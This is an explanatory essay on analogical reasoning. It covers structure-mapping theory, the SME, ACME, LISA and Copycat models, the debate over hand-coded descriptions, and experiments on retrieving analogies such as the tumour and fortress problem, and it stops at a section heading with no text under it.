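# Analogy as a Reasoning Tool: How It Transfers Structure Between Domains and How It Fails

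## What is an analogy, and what are the steps in reasoning from one?

An analogy is a likeness between two systems in which the same relations hold among the parts of each, whether or not the parts themselves are alike. This definition comes from *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025), and much of the vocabulary below is also from Dedre Gentner, a psychologist at Northwestern University. To reason by analogy is to take something true of the better-known system and guess that it also applies to the other. People do this all the time without remarking on it. For example, Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, point out that people who hear the proverb about locking the barn door after the horse has gone know it isn't about an actual barn.

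The source is the better-known system (Gentner and some others call it the base), and the target is the system the guess is about. A mapping is the set of correspondences between parts of the source and parts of the target.

### Water in a pipe, current in a wire

School physics supplies a good example. How much water runs through a pipe each second depends on the difference in pressure between its two ends and on how strongly the pipe resists the flow. For smooth, steady flow through a long straight pipe, Poiseuille's law gives the exact relation, and Ohm's law gives the matching one for electric current in a wire:

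pressure difference = flow × resistance

voltage = current × resistance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses this pair to illustrate physical laws that have the same mathematical form.

| Pipe (source) | Wire (target) |
|---|---|
| water | electric charge |
| pressure difference between the ends | voltage between the ends |
| volume of water passing per second | charge passing per second (current) |
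| resistance of the pipe | resistance of the wire |
| pump | battery |

Someone who understands pipes can now make a guess about wires. If a pressure difference of 6 units drives a flow of 2, the resistance is 3, and raising the pressure difference to 12 raises the flow to 4. Replacing pressure with voltage and flow with current gives the guess that doubling the voltage doubles the current. This is true for an ordinary metal wire at a steady temperature. A statement carried over in this way is called a candidate inference until somebody checks it.

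The facts about the pipe are of three kinds. An attribute is a property of a single object, such as the water being transparent or the pipe being round. A relation holds between two things, as when the pressure at one end of the pipe exceeds the pressure at the other. A higher-order relation connects facts, as when the pressure difference causes the flow. Gentner (1983) made these distinctions in *Structure-Mapping*, using a notation borrowed from logic. LARGE(x) is an attribute because it takes one argument, and COLLIDE(x, y) is a relation because it takes two. CAUSE[COLLIDE(x, y), STRIKE(y, z)] is a higher-order relation because its arguments are statements. *The Structure-Mapping Engine* (Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, 1989) describes a computer program built on this theory and gives each item a numerical order. An object has order 0, and a statement has an order one higher than the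 highest-ordered item inside it, so COLLIDE has order 1 and CAUSE, here, has order 2.

The distinction between attributes and relations is less clear than the notation suggests. "The pipe is large" describes one object, but it means large for a pipe, which is a comparison. Gentner counted a comparison as a relation only when both things compared belong to the domain under discussion. By this rule, being larger than the next pipe along is a relation, while being larger than pipes usually are is an attribute.

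### Analogy and other kinds of likeness

Gentner argued that an analogy depends on the relations two things share, whereas ordinary similarity grows with the number of features they share. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else. Both also tend to be cylindrical, but the analogy would be just as good if their shapes differed. Her arithmetical example is "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4". By most accounts 3 is more like 2 than like 200, yet "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400" is just as good an analogy, because only the relation "twice as great" matters.

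*Mechanisms of Analogical Learning* (Gentner, 1987) uses comparisons with water to distinguish analogy from other kinds of similarity. "Milk is like water" is a literal similarity because milk shares many of water's attributes and also behaves like water. "Heat is like water" is an analogy. Heat lacks attributes of water such as a surface, but a difference in temperature makes heat flow much as a difference in pressure makes water flow. "The glass tabletop gleamed like a pool of water" is a match of mere appearance, and it supports almost no further conclusions about the table.

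These kinds of comparison differ by degree, and two systems with the same relations come closer to literal similarity the more attributes they also share. The same sentence can also be a different kind of comparison for different listeners. *Language and the career of similarity* (Gentner and Rattermann, 1991) describes how people interpreted "A cloud is like a sponge". Five-year-olds said, for example, that both are round and fluffy. Nine-year-olds gave a mixture of this kind of answer and the adults' kind, which was that both store water and later give it back.

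### From comparison to argument

An argument by analogy draws a conclusion from a comparison. In the form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the premises are that the source and the target are alike in certain known respects and that the source has some further feature. The conclusion is that the target has that feature too, or a similar one. The conclusion can be false even if the premises are true. Theorists of argument still debate whether arguments by analogy are deductive, because adding an unstated general rule as a premise can make the conclusion follow.

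Aristotle never wrote of "arguments by analogy", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to two patterns he described. His argument from example (*paradeigma*) infers a general rule from an example and then applies the rule to a new case. For example, the war against the Phocians was an evil to their neighbours the Thebans, so war against neighbours is an evil, so it would be an evil for the Athenians to fight the Thebans, who are their neighbours. His argument from likeness (*homoiotes*) goes from one case to the other without a general rule. For example, if the same knowledge covers a thing and its contrary, then perhaps the same perception does too. Aristotle recommended this second pattern for debate with a doubtful opponent, since the opponent never has to grant a generalisation. It is also closer to what people now mean by reasoning from analogy, which is most useful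 when nobody knows the underlying rule.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse laid out analogical arguments in a table that is still in use, with one column for each domain and corresponding items side by side. The horizontal relations, across the columns, are the likenesses and differences between the domains. Within each column, the vertical relations are how facts in that domain depend on one another, as the flow in a pipe depends on the pressure. A second set of terms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to John Maynard Keynes's 1921 work, classifies the rows. The known likenesses are the positive analogy and the known differences are the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that nobody has yet checked in the target, and any new inference has to come from these features.

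Here is the table for a student who has learned Ohm's law but does not yet know what gives a wire its resistance.

| Pipe (source) | Wire (target) | Kind of analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Flow grows in proportion to pressure difference | Current grows in proportion to voltage | Positive |
| Water pours from the end of a cut pipe | Current stops when someone cuts the wire | Negative |
| A longer pipe resists more | Does a longer wire resist more? | Neutral |
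| Doubling the radius divides the resistance by 16 | Does the same hold for a wire? | Neutral |

The inference in the third row is correct. The textbook chapter *Viscosity and Laminar Flow; Poiseuille's Law* notes that a long tube has more resistance than a short one, and the same is true of wires. The inference in the fourth row is wrong, because doubling the radius of a wire divides its resistance by 4. The student could not have told these two rows apart by reading across, because the known similarities supported both equally. The difference is in the vertical relations. The inference about the radius depends on drag against the wall, which affects water in a pipe but not charges in a wire. Widening a pipe therefore reduces resistance both by making more room and by letting more of the water flow far from the wall. Charges in a metal meet resistance throughout the wire, so widening it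 only makes more room.

### Finding an idea and supporting one

Analogies help people come up with ideas and give them reasons to take ideas seriously. These two uses are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which one analogy did both. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds, chemically similar to morphine, as treatments for spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice bend into an S, which until then only morphine had done. Schaumann guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people showed that it was an effective painkiller. The bent tails gave Schaumann the idea and some reason to pursue it with this compound before others, but only the tests could establish that meperidine relieves pain in people.

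An analogy can give strong support for its conclusion. Engineers have predicted stresses in a planned structure by building a system of water pipes, because the equations for an ideal fluid match those for twisting. Within the limits of the idealisation, they can calculate a quantity in the structure from the corresponding quantity measured in the water. The support can also be very weak, as when the arguer claims only that the conclusion is worth considering.

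The conclusion of an argument by analogy is usually called "plausible", which can mean two things. The first is that the conclusion is probable to some degree. John Stuart Mill took this view in the nineteenth century, holding that each resemblance not known to be irrelevant makes the conclusion more probable. The second is prima facie plausibility, which means that the idea has enough in its favour to deserve investigation, without being assigned a numerical probability. In mathematics, for example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter. By analogy, one may conjecture that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. This conjecture is worth trying to prove even without an estimate of how likely it is to be true.

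The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises keeping the two senses apart, since nobody has a reliable way of translating one into the other. This seems right, and it guards against the common mistake of assuming that an idea that deserves a test will probably pass it.

### The steps in order

Falkenhainer and colleagues divide reasoning from an analogy into three stages, and Gentner in 1987 listed five. The list below divides it further, into six. The example, which Gentner and Smith take from John Sterman and colleagues at MIT, explains carbon dioxide in the atmosphere by comparing it to water in a bathtub.

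1. Retrieval. Someone puzzling over carbon dioxide thinks of a bathtub. Memory, however, tends to offer cases that look like the target, and a useful source that looks nothing like it may never come to mind.

2. Mapping. The tub goes with the atmosphere, the tap with emissions, and the drain with whatever removes carbon dioxide from the air. People prefer to match a whole connected system over a single shared fact, a preference known as systematicity. The usual mistake is to pair things because they look alike when they play different parts; another is to let one item, such as the drain, stand for two things at once.

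3. Inference. The water level falls only if more water drains out than runs in, so carbon dioxide will fall only if removal exceeds emissions. The danger at this point is carrying over facts that have nothing to do with the matched system, such as the fact that adding bubble bath makes for a pleasant evening.

4. Adaptation. A bathtub responds to the tap almost at once, whereas carbon dioxide levels take decades to show a change in emissions, so the inference needs a different timescale before it fits. A reasoner who skips this will expect results far too soon. Gentner and Smith treat adaptation as part of evaluation and report that people accept an inference more readily when it is easy to adapt.

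5. Evaluation. Gentner lists the checks: the correspondences must be consistent, the inference must not contradict what people already know about the target, and, where there is a goal, it should bear on that goal. A neat mapping can pass for evidence, and then nobody looks at the target itself. Sometimes nobody can look yet, as with a prediction about the future.

6. Abstraction of a schema. With the tub and the atmosphere side by side, a student may drop the details and keep the pattern: a stock rises while inflow exceeds outflow and falls when outflow exceeds inflow. That pattern, the schema, then applies to cash flow as well. If too much of the bathroom stays in it, the student will not recognise the next case.

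People don't always follow these steps as listed. Gentner suspected that within the mapping step, people try out correspondences opportunistically, in no fixed order. Some steps can also be skipped. A teacher or an opponent in a debate usually supplies both the source and the target, so there is nothing to retrieve, and many people use an analogy once without forming a schema from it. Mapping is the step that Gentner and Smith find in every case.

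## How is one domain mapped onto another?

The parts of two four-part systems can be paired one-to-one in 24 ways, most of them useless. Yet people who hear that the atom is like the solar system match the nucleus to the sun without considering the electron. Theories of mapping are attempts to explain how people find the intended pairing, and which facts about the source they then carry over.

### Attributes, relations and systems

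In 1983 Gentner proposed that people interpret an analogy by three rules, which make up structure-mapping theory:

1. Drop the attributes of objects.
2. Try to keep the relations between objects.
3. In choosing which relations to keep, prefer those that belong to a connected system, held together by higher-order relations.

The last rule is Gentner's exact statement of systematicity. Her main example was Ernest Rutherford's early model of the atom, in which electrons circle a nucleus as planets circle the sun.

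| Solar system (source) | Kind of fact | Atom (target) |
|---|---|---|
| The sun is yellow | Attribute | Dropped |
| The sun attracts the planet | Relation in the system | The nucleus attracts the electron |
| The planet revolves around the sun | Relation in the system | The electron revolves around the nucleus |
| The sun is more massive than the planet | Relation in the system | The nucleus is more massive than the electron |
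| The sun is hotter than the planet | Isolated relation | Dropped |

"Hotter than" and "more massive than" have the same form, since each compares the sun with the planet. What separates them is how they connect to everything else. If the sun's attraction weakened, the planet would move further away, other things being equal. If the planet were more massive than the sun, the sun would revolve around the planet. Changing the temperatures would do nothing of the kind. The equations for the orbit show the same thing:

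force = G × mass of sun × mass of planet ÷ distance²

force = mass of planet × its acceleration = mass of sun × its acceleration

For the atom, the charges of the nucleus and the electron replace the two masses in the first line, a different constant replaces G, and the second line keeps its form. Temperature appears in neither version. The match isn't perfect, because in the solar system mass both produces the pull and resists being moved, whereas in the atom charge produces the pull and mass provides the resistance. Gentner did not suppose that listeners know these equations. A vague sense that force, mass and motion are related is enough.

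Which relations carry over also depends on the target. Falkenhainer and colleagues point out that if somebody used the solar system to explain a home heating system, temperature would carry over and the facts about orbits would not. When the target is the atom, knowledge about the sun's heat helps only if the atom has something similar to match.

Gentner's rules depend only on the form of what a person knows, not its content. Suppose someone explains heat loss from a house by saying that heat is like water. The listener knows that a vessel of water can have a lid, and also that puncturing the vessel causes the water to flow out. The second fact is the useful one, and the theory selects it because a statement about causes is of a higher order. Gentner considered a rule that favours causes, but decided against it because many good analogies are not causal. She also rejected a rule favouring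 "appropriate" knowledge, because it would be vague and because people can understand an analogy and still think it a bad one.

### The Structure-Mapping Engine, step by step

The Structure-Mapping Engine (SME) is a program that implements these rules. In an example from Falkenhainer and colleagues, a pipe joins a large beaker of water to a small vial, and a metal bar joins a cup of warm coffee to an ice cube. The program receives two lists of statements, written in logical notation but shown here in English.

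| Water (source) | Heat (target) |
|---|---|
| Water flows from the beaker to the vial through the pipe | Heat flows from the coffee to the ice cube through the bar |
| The beaker's pressure is greater than the vial's | The coffee's temperature is greater than the ice cube's |
| The pressure difference causes the flow | (nothing) |
| The beaker's diameter is greater than the vial's | (nothing) |
| The water is liquid and has a flat top | The coffee is liquid and has a flat top |

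**Local matches.** SME pairs statements that use the same relation or attribute, such as "flows" with "flows", and then pairs the items that fill corresponding places in those statements. Relations must be identical, but measurable quantities may differ, so pressure can be paired with temperature. The 14 local matches found at this stage need not be consistent with one another. For example, SME pairs "greater temperature" with both "greater pressure" and "greater diameter", and it pairs water with both heat (because both flow) and coffee (because both have the same attributes).

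**Consistency checks.** A mapping must be one-to-one, meaning that no item on either side has two partners. It must also have parallel connectivity: if two statements correspond, so must the things they are about. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, write this condition as

Map(R(x₁, x₂)) = R′(y₁, y₂) ⇒ Map(x₁) = y₁ and Map(x₂) = y₂

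Gentner and Forbus (2025) illustrate both conditions with "Fido chased Fluffy. Likewise, Fluffy chased Squeaky." Matching the two chases pairs Fido with Fluffy and Fluffy with Squeaky. The Fluffy in the first sentence then cannot also be paired with the Fluffy in the second, even though they are the same cat. In the water example, coffee cannot be paired with both the beaker and the water.

**Merging.** SME next combines the local matches into the largest sets that pass both checks. The pressure match and the flow match end up in the same set because, in the description of the water, one causes the other. Three global mappings result:

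| Global mapping | Objects paired | Score | Candidate inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure with temperature, flow with flow | beaker–coffee, vial–ice cube, water–heat, pipe–bar | 5.99 | The temperature difference causes the heat flow |
| Diameter with temperature | beaker–coffee, vial–ice cube | 3.94 | None |
| Liquid with liquid, flat top with flat top | water–coffee | 2.44 | None |

A global mapping's score is the sum of its local matches' scores. A local match can earn points directly, for example 0.5 when two relations are the same, and it passes 80 per cent of its score down to the matches between its arguments. If two sources of support contribute *a* and *b* to a match, its score is *a* + *b* − *ab*, which never exceeds 1.

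For example, the match between the two "greater than" statements scores 0.65. It passes down 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52 to the match between the beaker's pressure and the coffee's temperature, which already has a score of 0.4. Combining the two gives 0.52 + 0.4 − (0.52 × 0.4) = 0.712. Falkenhainer and colleagues give some of the values below, and the others follow from their rules.

| Local match in the winning mapping | Support from above | Score |
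|---|---|---|
| Greater pressure – greater temperature | None | 0.650 |
| Flow of water – flow of heat | None | 0.790 |
| Beaker's pressure – coffee's temperature | 0.52 from "greater" | 0.712 |
| Vial's pressure – ice cube's temperature | 0.52 from "greater" | 0.712 |
| Beaker – coffee | 0.63 from flow, 0.57 from pressure, 0.57 from diameter | 0.932 |
| Vial – ice cube | 0.63 from flow, 0.57 from pressure, 0.57 from diameter | 0.932 |
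| Water – heat | 0.63 from flow | 0.632 |
| Pipe – bar | 0.63 from flow | 0.632 |
| Total | | 5.99 |

The program implements systematicity by passing points down in this way, so objects that take part in a large matching structure collect points from everything above them. The "both are liquid" match scores 0.79 by itself, more than the 0.65 for the match between the pressure and temperature differences, but it passes points down to little else. The beaker–coffee pair also gains points from the diameter match, even though that match belongs to a rival mapping, because the program scores each local match only once.

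The scores are not probabilities, and Falkenhainer and colleagues acknowledge that longer descriptions tend to get higher scores because the total is a plain sum. The scores can be used to rank interpretations of one analogy, but not to compare it with a completely different one.

To make **candidate inferences**, SME looks for statements in the source that contain matched statements but have no partner in the target. Here it finds "the pressure difference causes the flow" and substitutes the corresponding items to get "the temperature difference causes the heat flow". It does not infer that the coffee is wider than the ice cube, because the statement about diameters is not connected to anything in the winning mapping. If the description of heat had left out the flow, SME would have inferred that too, along with a hypothetical entity corresponding to the water, much as physicists once supposed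 that heat was a fluid, caloric. SME cannot check any of these inferences against the world.

Falkenhainer and colleagues also removed the rule that relations must be identical. The number of local matches rose from 14 to 74 and the number of global mappings from 3 to 26, with four tied for first place. One inference was the meaningless claim that the coffee's being liquid is greater than the ice cube's diameter. Even a program built to demonstrate the importance of structure therefore also needed some check that the matched relations mean the same thing.

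### Do people map this way?

Gentner's early evidence came from asking people to interpret comparisons such as "A cigarette is like a time bomb". Judges who did not know the theory classified each statement in the answers as an attribute or a relation. The interpretations contained more relations than attributes, but the same people's descriptions of each object on its own did not. People also rated analogies higher when they had written more about relations in their interpretations.

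That supports keeping relations over attributes, but systematicity is a further claim. An experiment by Lassaline in 1996 comes closer to testing it. *Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling* (Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017) describes how participants read about pairs of imaginary animals that shared some properties, such as dry flaky skin, and judged how likely one animal was to have a further property of the other. Participants were more confident when told that a shared property caused the further one, but not when told of a relation that had no connection with the further property. SME's scores for the inferences showed the same pattern.

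The result fits systematicity, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people know effects tend to follow their causes. Experiments that use causal relations can't easily separate a preference for connected structure from ordinary causal reasoning. Gentner reported in a 2025 survey that the question is still in dispute. Lee and Holyoak argued in 2008 that causal analogies need their own processes, while defenders of a single process reply that people show the same pattern of inference in mathematical and perceptual analogies.

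Some better evidence for SME comes from response times, which test a prediction that was far from obvious. People are quick to say that two very different things are different. SME explains this by the small number of local matches, which lets the comparison stop early. But SME predicts that people asked to *name* a difference will be faster when the two things are very similar. People tend to name differences between parts that play the same role in both things, such as the handles of two cups. These differences emerge only once the mapping is complete, and similar things take less time to map. Sagi, Gentner and Lovett found this reversal in 2012, and Forbus and colleagues know of no other model that predicts it.

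### Structure, meaning and purpose

SME does not take an analogy's purpose into account. In structure-mapping theory, a person's goals affect which source comes to mind and what happens to the inferences afterwards, but not the mapping itself. By contrast, in 1985 Keith Holyoak, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, defined analogy as similarity with respect to a goal and held that goals steer the mapping. Falkenhainer and colleagues objected that people also use analogies when they have no problem to solve, and sometimes notice a likeness unrelated to their goals.

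Holyoak and the philosopher Paul Thagard then combined elements of both views in their multiconstraint theory, which holds that three constraints shape a mapping at once. Structure favours consistent, one-to-one correspondences, meaning favours pairing things with similar meanings, and purpose favours correspondences that matter to the reasoner's goal. None of these constraints is absolute, so two strong ones can override the third.

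Their 1989 program, ACME (the Analogical Constraint Mapping Engine), is a network with one unit for each possible pairing. In the atom example, one unit would stand for "sun–nucleus" and another for "sun–electron". These two pairings conflict, so they are linked and each reduces the other's activity. "Sun–nucleus" and "planet–electron" are compatible, so each raises the other's. A separate unit for meaning sends activity to pairings of words with similar senses, and one for purpose sends activity to pairings that the user has marked as important. The program updates all the units repeatedly until the activity settles, and the most active pairings make up the mapping.

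Because ACME treats similarity of meaning as a pressure rather than a requirement, it can solve puzzles that SME's ordinary rules cannot. Suppose that Steve is smart, Bill is smart and tall, and Tom is tall and timid. Among the dogs, Fido is hungry, Rover is hungry and friendly, and Blackie is friendly and frisky. The task is to match each man with a dog and each human trait with a dog's trait. Only Steve and Fido have a single trait, so they match, and "smart" matches "hungry". Bill then matches Rover, which pairs "tall" with "friendly", and Tom matches Blackie, which pairs "timid" with "frisky". People can work this out even though being smart is nothing like being hungry. SME's ordinary rules cannot start the mapping because the two lists have no trait words in common.

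ACME's flexibility has drawbacks. Forbus and colleagues, who support a rival model, list three faults. ACME could match one item with several others, which people avoid doing. It settled on a single mapping, whereas people can consider more than one. And it could infer a missing fact only when someone indicated what to look for. The last fault seems the most serious, since new inferences are much of the reason for using an analogy.

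The two camps have since moved closer together on the role of purpose. SME now accepts instructions from a larger program about which pairings to require or forbid. A program processing a text about the greenhouse effect, for example, can require SME to pair the glass with the atmosphere. Holyoak has continued to study purpose in a related area, and *Beyond Analogy* (Ichien and Holyoak, 2026) deals with pragmatic constraints on how people produce and understand metaphors.

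### What LISA adds about working memory

ACME evaluates every possible pairing at once, which no person could do. In 1997 John Hummel and Holyoak published LISA (Learning and Inference with Schemas and Analogies), a model with limits closer to a person's. To represent "the sun attracts the planet", a mind has to record which one does the attracting. LISA records this through timing. The units for "sun" fire in step with those for "attracts", and a moment later the units for "planet" fire in step with those for "is attracted".

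LISA can take turns among only about four to six such pairs before they start to blur together, which is enough for two or three short statements. It therefore has to map a long analogy in batches, storing the correspondences from each batch to guide the next, so the order in which statements are considered matters. If someone considers "the sun attracts the planet" together with "this makes the planet revolve", each statement helps to place the other. Some of that help is lost if the two fall into separate batches.

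This explains why people find some mappings hard even when they know all the relevant facts, which SME's original algorithm does not explain. Experiments by Waltz and colleagues in 2000 support the general idea. People matching objects between two pictures relied more on the objects' appearance and less on their roles when a second task took up working memory.

LISA also differs from SME over direction. It starts with statements from one side, usually the source, and looks for partners on the other. SME first lines up both sides without favouring either, and projects inferences only at the end. Gentner and Forbus support SME's approach with an experiment by Wolff and Gentner on metaphors that make sense in only one direction, such as "Some salesmen are bulldozers." People who had to respond within half a second found the normal and reversed versions equally comprehensible. Given 1.6 seconds,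 people strongly preferred the normal one.

This counts against a model that starts from the source, but not decisively. People gave low ratings to scrambled sentences even at half a second, so they had registered some meaning by then. But that might have been only a quick sense that bulldozers and salesmen have something in common, before any mapping had begun.

### Copycat and the letter strings

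SME, ACME and LISA all start from finished descriptions. Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell thought that arriving at the description was the interesting part, and they studied it in a world small enough to fit in a program. Their program, Copycat, solves puzzles like this one: if *abc* becomes *abd*, what does *ijk* become? (Researchers now also give such puzzles to language models.)

Most people answer *ijl* because they see the change as "replace the last letter with the next letter of the alphabet". Someone who saw it as "replace the last letter with *d*" would answer *ijd*, which is defensible but rather literal-minded. The strings don't determine which description is right.

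Copycat starts with only the letters and their positions. Many small procedures, chosen partly at random, look for features such as two letters that follow each other in the alphabet, or a run of letters that could form a group. Others propose correspondences between the strings, or a rule for the change. These procedures all run during the same period, so a promising correspondence can affect how the program describes the letters, and vice versa. A number called the temperature measures how poorly the results fit together so far. Copycat chooses more randomly when the temperature is high and less randomly as it falls.

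Now replace *ijk* with *xyz*. The obvious rule fails, because *z* has no next letter, and Copycat's alphabet does not start again at *a*. One way out is to retreat to the literal rule and answer *xyd*. A neater solution begins by noticing that *abc* starts at the beginning of the alphabet while *xyz* stops at the end. If *a* corresponds to *z*, then "first" has become "last", and other concepts have to change with it:

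| In *abc* | In *xyz* |
|---|---|
| First letter of the alphabet | Last letter of the alphabet |
| Leftmost | Rightmost |
| Rightmost | Leftmost |
| Next letter | Previous letter |

In one of Hofstadter and Mitchell's letter puzzles, *abc* changes to *abd*, and the task is to change *xyz* in the same way. If the rule "replace the rightmost letter with the next letter" becomes "replace the leftmost letter with the previous letter", the answer is *wyz*. Hofstadter and Mitchell called such a change of concept a slippage. Their program, Copycat, allows slippages through a network that links related concepts, such as "next" and "previous". The network brings these concepts closer together when the puzzle makes the link between them relevant.

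Because of the randomness, Copycat does not always give the same answer. On this puzzle, most runs ended in *xyd*. The minority that found *wyz* tended to end at lower temperatures, so by the program's own measure the less common answer was more coherent. Many people likewise would not have thought of *wyz* but prefer it once they see it.

### The dispute over hand-coded descriptions

In the water example, a person wrote the two lists that SME received, using the word "flow" for both water and heat and leaving out the smell of the coffee. If the lists had said that water "pours" and heat "spreads", the 1989 program would not have matched them. Seeing that both are kinds of flow is arguably most of the analogy, and the person did that before the program ran.

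In 1992, David Chalmers, Robert French and Hofstadter objected that programs such as SME receive only the facts the analogy needs, already arranged so that the match will show, and that finding the match afterwards is not much of an achievement. Their deeper point was that the right description of a thing depends on what it is being compared with. Comparing DNA with a zipper requires knowing that it has two strands that separate, while comparing it with a computer program requires knowing that its sequence carries instructions. A description prepared in advance will either leave out something necessary or include so much that the useful facts are hard to find. They concluded that describing and mapping have to happen together, as they do in Copycat.

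Falkenhainer and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in 1989, when they warned that adjusting SME for each example would produce only a series of "wind-up toys". To avoid this, they used fixed sets of rules, kept to a standard vocabulary across their stories, and tried descriptions produced by other programs. In a comparison of water and heat, some of those descriptions gave fewer false interpretations than many written by hand. But they also reported a result that helps their critics, because it shows that the way facts are written down matters a great deal. SME took 53 minutes on one problem, and rewriting the description to give it more connected structure cut this to 34 seconds.

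In 1998, Forbus, Gentner and two colleagues answered the objection by defending a matcher that works on any subject. They argued that it can alternate with the processes that build and revise descriptions and need not be merged with them. Forbus and colleagues have since added that Copycat's mapping depends on procedures built for its own subject. This is a fair reply, because although nobody wrote out the solution to *xyz* for Copycat, its designers chose its concepts, such as "next" and "leftmost", and the links that let one concept replace another.

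The more convincing reply has been to stop writing the descriptions by hand. Forbus and colleagues agree that hand-coding lets researchers shape a result, often without knowing it, and note that ACME and LISA had been tested only on hand-coded examples. According to Gentner and Forbus, other systems have computed most of SME's inputs over the past two decades. One of them, CogSketch, works out relations such as "above" and "inside" from drawings. For puzzles of the form "A is to B as C is to what?", researchers copied the shapes into CogSketch, which produced the descriptions. SME compared A with B and C with each possible answer, then compared the results. A related model reached the 61st percentile on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used intelligence test in which people complete patterns of shapes. Other projects have taken their descriptions from text, including stories used to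 study moral decisions.

These systems also give some evidence on whether larger descriptions would give a matcher too much to process. Forbus and colleagues collected 5,843 comparisons from five projects. In physics problems, thermodynamics problems and moral decisions, SME formed on average only 2 to 4 per cent of the local matches that were theoretically possible. In the two visual tasks, where the descriptions were often small, it formed about 30 per cent.

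This largely answers the charge that researchers tailor each description to the analogy. People still choose the vocabulary, since CogSketch can only report relations it was programmed to recognise, but they choose it once for many problems and without knowing which analogies will come up. The deeper objection, that descriptions depend on the comparison, has held up better, and SME's developers have in effect accepted some of it. Gentner and Forbus allow two different relations to match if a more general one covers both, so racing around after someone and repeatedly texting someone can both count as pursuing. When the program for shape puzzles finds no good answer, it redescribes the shapes, for instance as rotated where it had first described them as reflected. People take longer on puzzles where the program has to do this, which suggests that they also revise their descriptions.

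## Why do people often miss the analogy that would help?

SME starts with two descriptions, but a person with a problem usually has only one and must retrieve the other from memory. Retrieval fails more often than mapping does, even when the person learned the useful case a few minutes earlier.

### The tumour and the fortress

The best-known evidence comes from a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient will die unless a doctor destroys a tumour in their stomach, but surgery is impossible. Strong rays would destroy the tumour along with the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they are strong only where they meet. About one person in ten thinks of this without help.

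In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a story with the same solution. A general wants to capture a fortress at the centre of a country. The roads to it are full of mines, which small groups can cross safely but a large force would set off. The attack needs the whole army, so the general divides it into small groups and sends them down different roads to arrive at the same time.

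| Fortress (source) | Tumour (target) |
|---|---|
| The general wants to capture the fortress | The doctor wants to destroy the tumour |
| The whole army on one road would set off the mines | Strong rays along one path would destroy healthy tissue |
| One small group is too weak to take the fortress | One weak ray is too weak to destroy the tumour |
| Small groups converge by many roads | Candidate inference: weak rays converge from many directions |

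The match is flawed because the mines threaten the army itself, whereas the rays threaten the tissue around the tumour. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) note in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* that Mark Keane addressed this in a later replication and got much the same results.

In one of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, 47 students read the story, were told it might contain a hint, and could look back at it while they worked. Of these, 76 per cent proposed converging rays, at least in part, compared with 8 per cent of students who read no story. A third group read about a general who sends troops down many roads to put on an impressive parade. This story had the same roads and solution but a different problem, and only 49 per cent of the group solved the tumour problem. A closer structural match therefore helps even when people know which source to use.

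Gick and Holyoak then tested whether students would think of the fortress story on their own. The students memorised three stories, supposedly for a study of recall, and the fortress story was the second. Of the 12 students who were told that one of the stories might help with the tumour problem, 11 solved it. Of the 15 who got no hint, 3 solved it, though 2 of them only partially, and those 2 said they had not considered using the stories. Both groups remembered the fortress story about equally well, recalling on average 32 and 34 of its 43 statements.

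These groups were small, and the rates varied from one experiment to the next. When students memorised only the fortress story, 43 per cent solved the problem before any hint and 76 per cent had solved it by the end. Students who had already struggled with the tumour problem before reading the story were no better at recognising the answer in it than the others.

Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, give the typical rates:

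| Condition | Students who find the converging rays |
|---|---|
| No story | about 10% |
| After the story, no hint | about 30% |
| After the story, with a hint to use it | about 75% |

The hint does not explain how the story corresponds to the problem, so the 45 per cent of students who succeed only after the hint must have remembered the story and been able to map it, but not thought to use it. A second try can't explain the whole gap, because in the three-story experiment the hint came before the first attempt. About a quarter of students fail even with the hint, so mapping and adaptation also cause some trouble, but less than retrieval does.

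Since about 10 per cent would have found the solution anyway, Holyoak and Koh estimate that only about 20 per cent recall and apply the story unprompted. Even this may be too high, because the problem came straight after the story and some students may have guessed that the two were connected. When Spencer and Weisberg put a delay or a change of setting between them in 1986, they found no sign that people used the story without a hint.

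### Which stories come back

Gentner and colleagues asked people to report whatever a new story reminded them of, without giving them a problem to solve. Thirty MIT students read 32 stories, 18 of which mattered for the experiment. About a week later, they read 18 new stories, each related to one of the originals, and wrote down any original that came to mind.

One original story was about Karla, an old hawk. A hunter with featherless arrows shoots at her and misses. She realises he wants her feathers and offers him a few, and he gratefully promises never to shoot at a hawk again. Each student later read one of three related stories. Some shared its characters and setting (surface similarity), and others shared its pattern of causes (structural similarity). All three shared its main events, such as an attack and a promise.

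| New story | Shared with Karla's story | Originals recalled | Soundness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Surface match:* an eagle gives a sportsman feathers so that he will promise not to attack eagles, and he later shoots her with a bolt that carries them | Characters and events | 78% | 2.80 |
| *Analogy:* a country survives a badly aimed missile attack and offers to sell the attacker its computers, and the attacker promises peace | Events and plot | 44% | 4.40 |
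| *Events only:* a country sells its neighbour computers in return for a promise of peace, and the neighbour later attacks with missiles that those computers guide | Events | 25% | 2.74 |

Similar characters raised recall from 25 to 78 per cent, while a similar plot raised it only to 44 per cent. After the memory test, the same students rated the soundness of each pair, meaning how well conclusions about one story would carry over to the other. They rated the surface matches hardly any sounder than the pairs that shared only events, even though the surface matches had led them to recall the most stories. The figures are averages over all 18 sets of stories.

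The instructions for the soundness ratings may have put students off the surface matches, because they described a poor match as one with a "superficial" resemblance. Gentner and colleagues removed this wording in their next experiment, and soundness still depended on shared relations. They also used a recognition test to check whether people had failed to store the plots. People could tell possible matches apart by their relational structure, so they had stored that information.

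### Structure helps retrieval too

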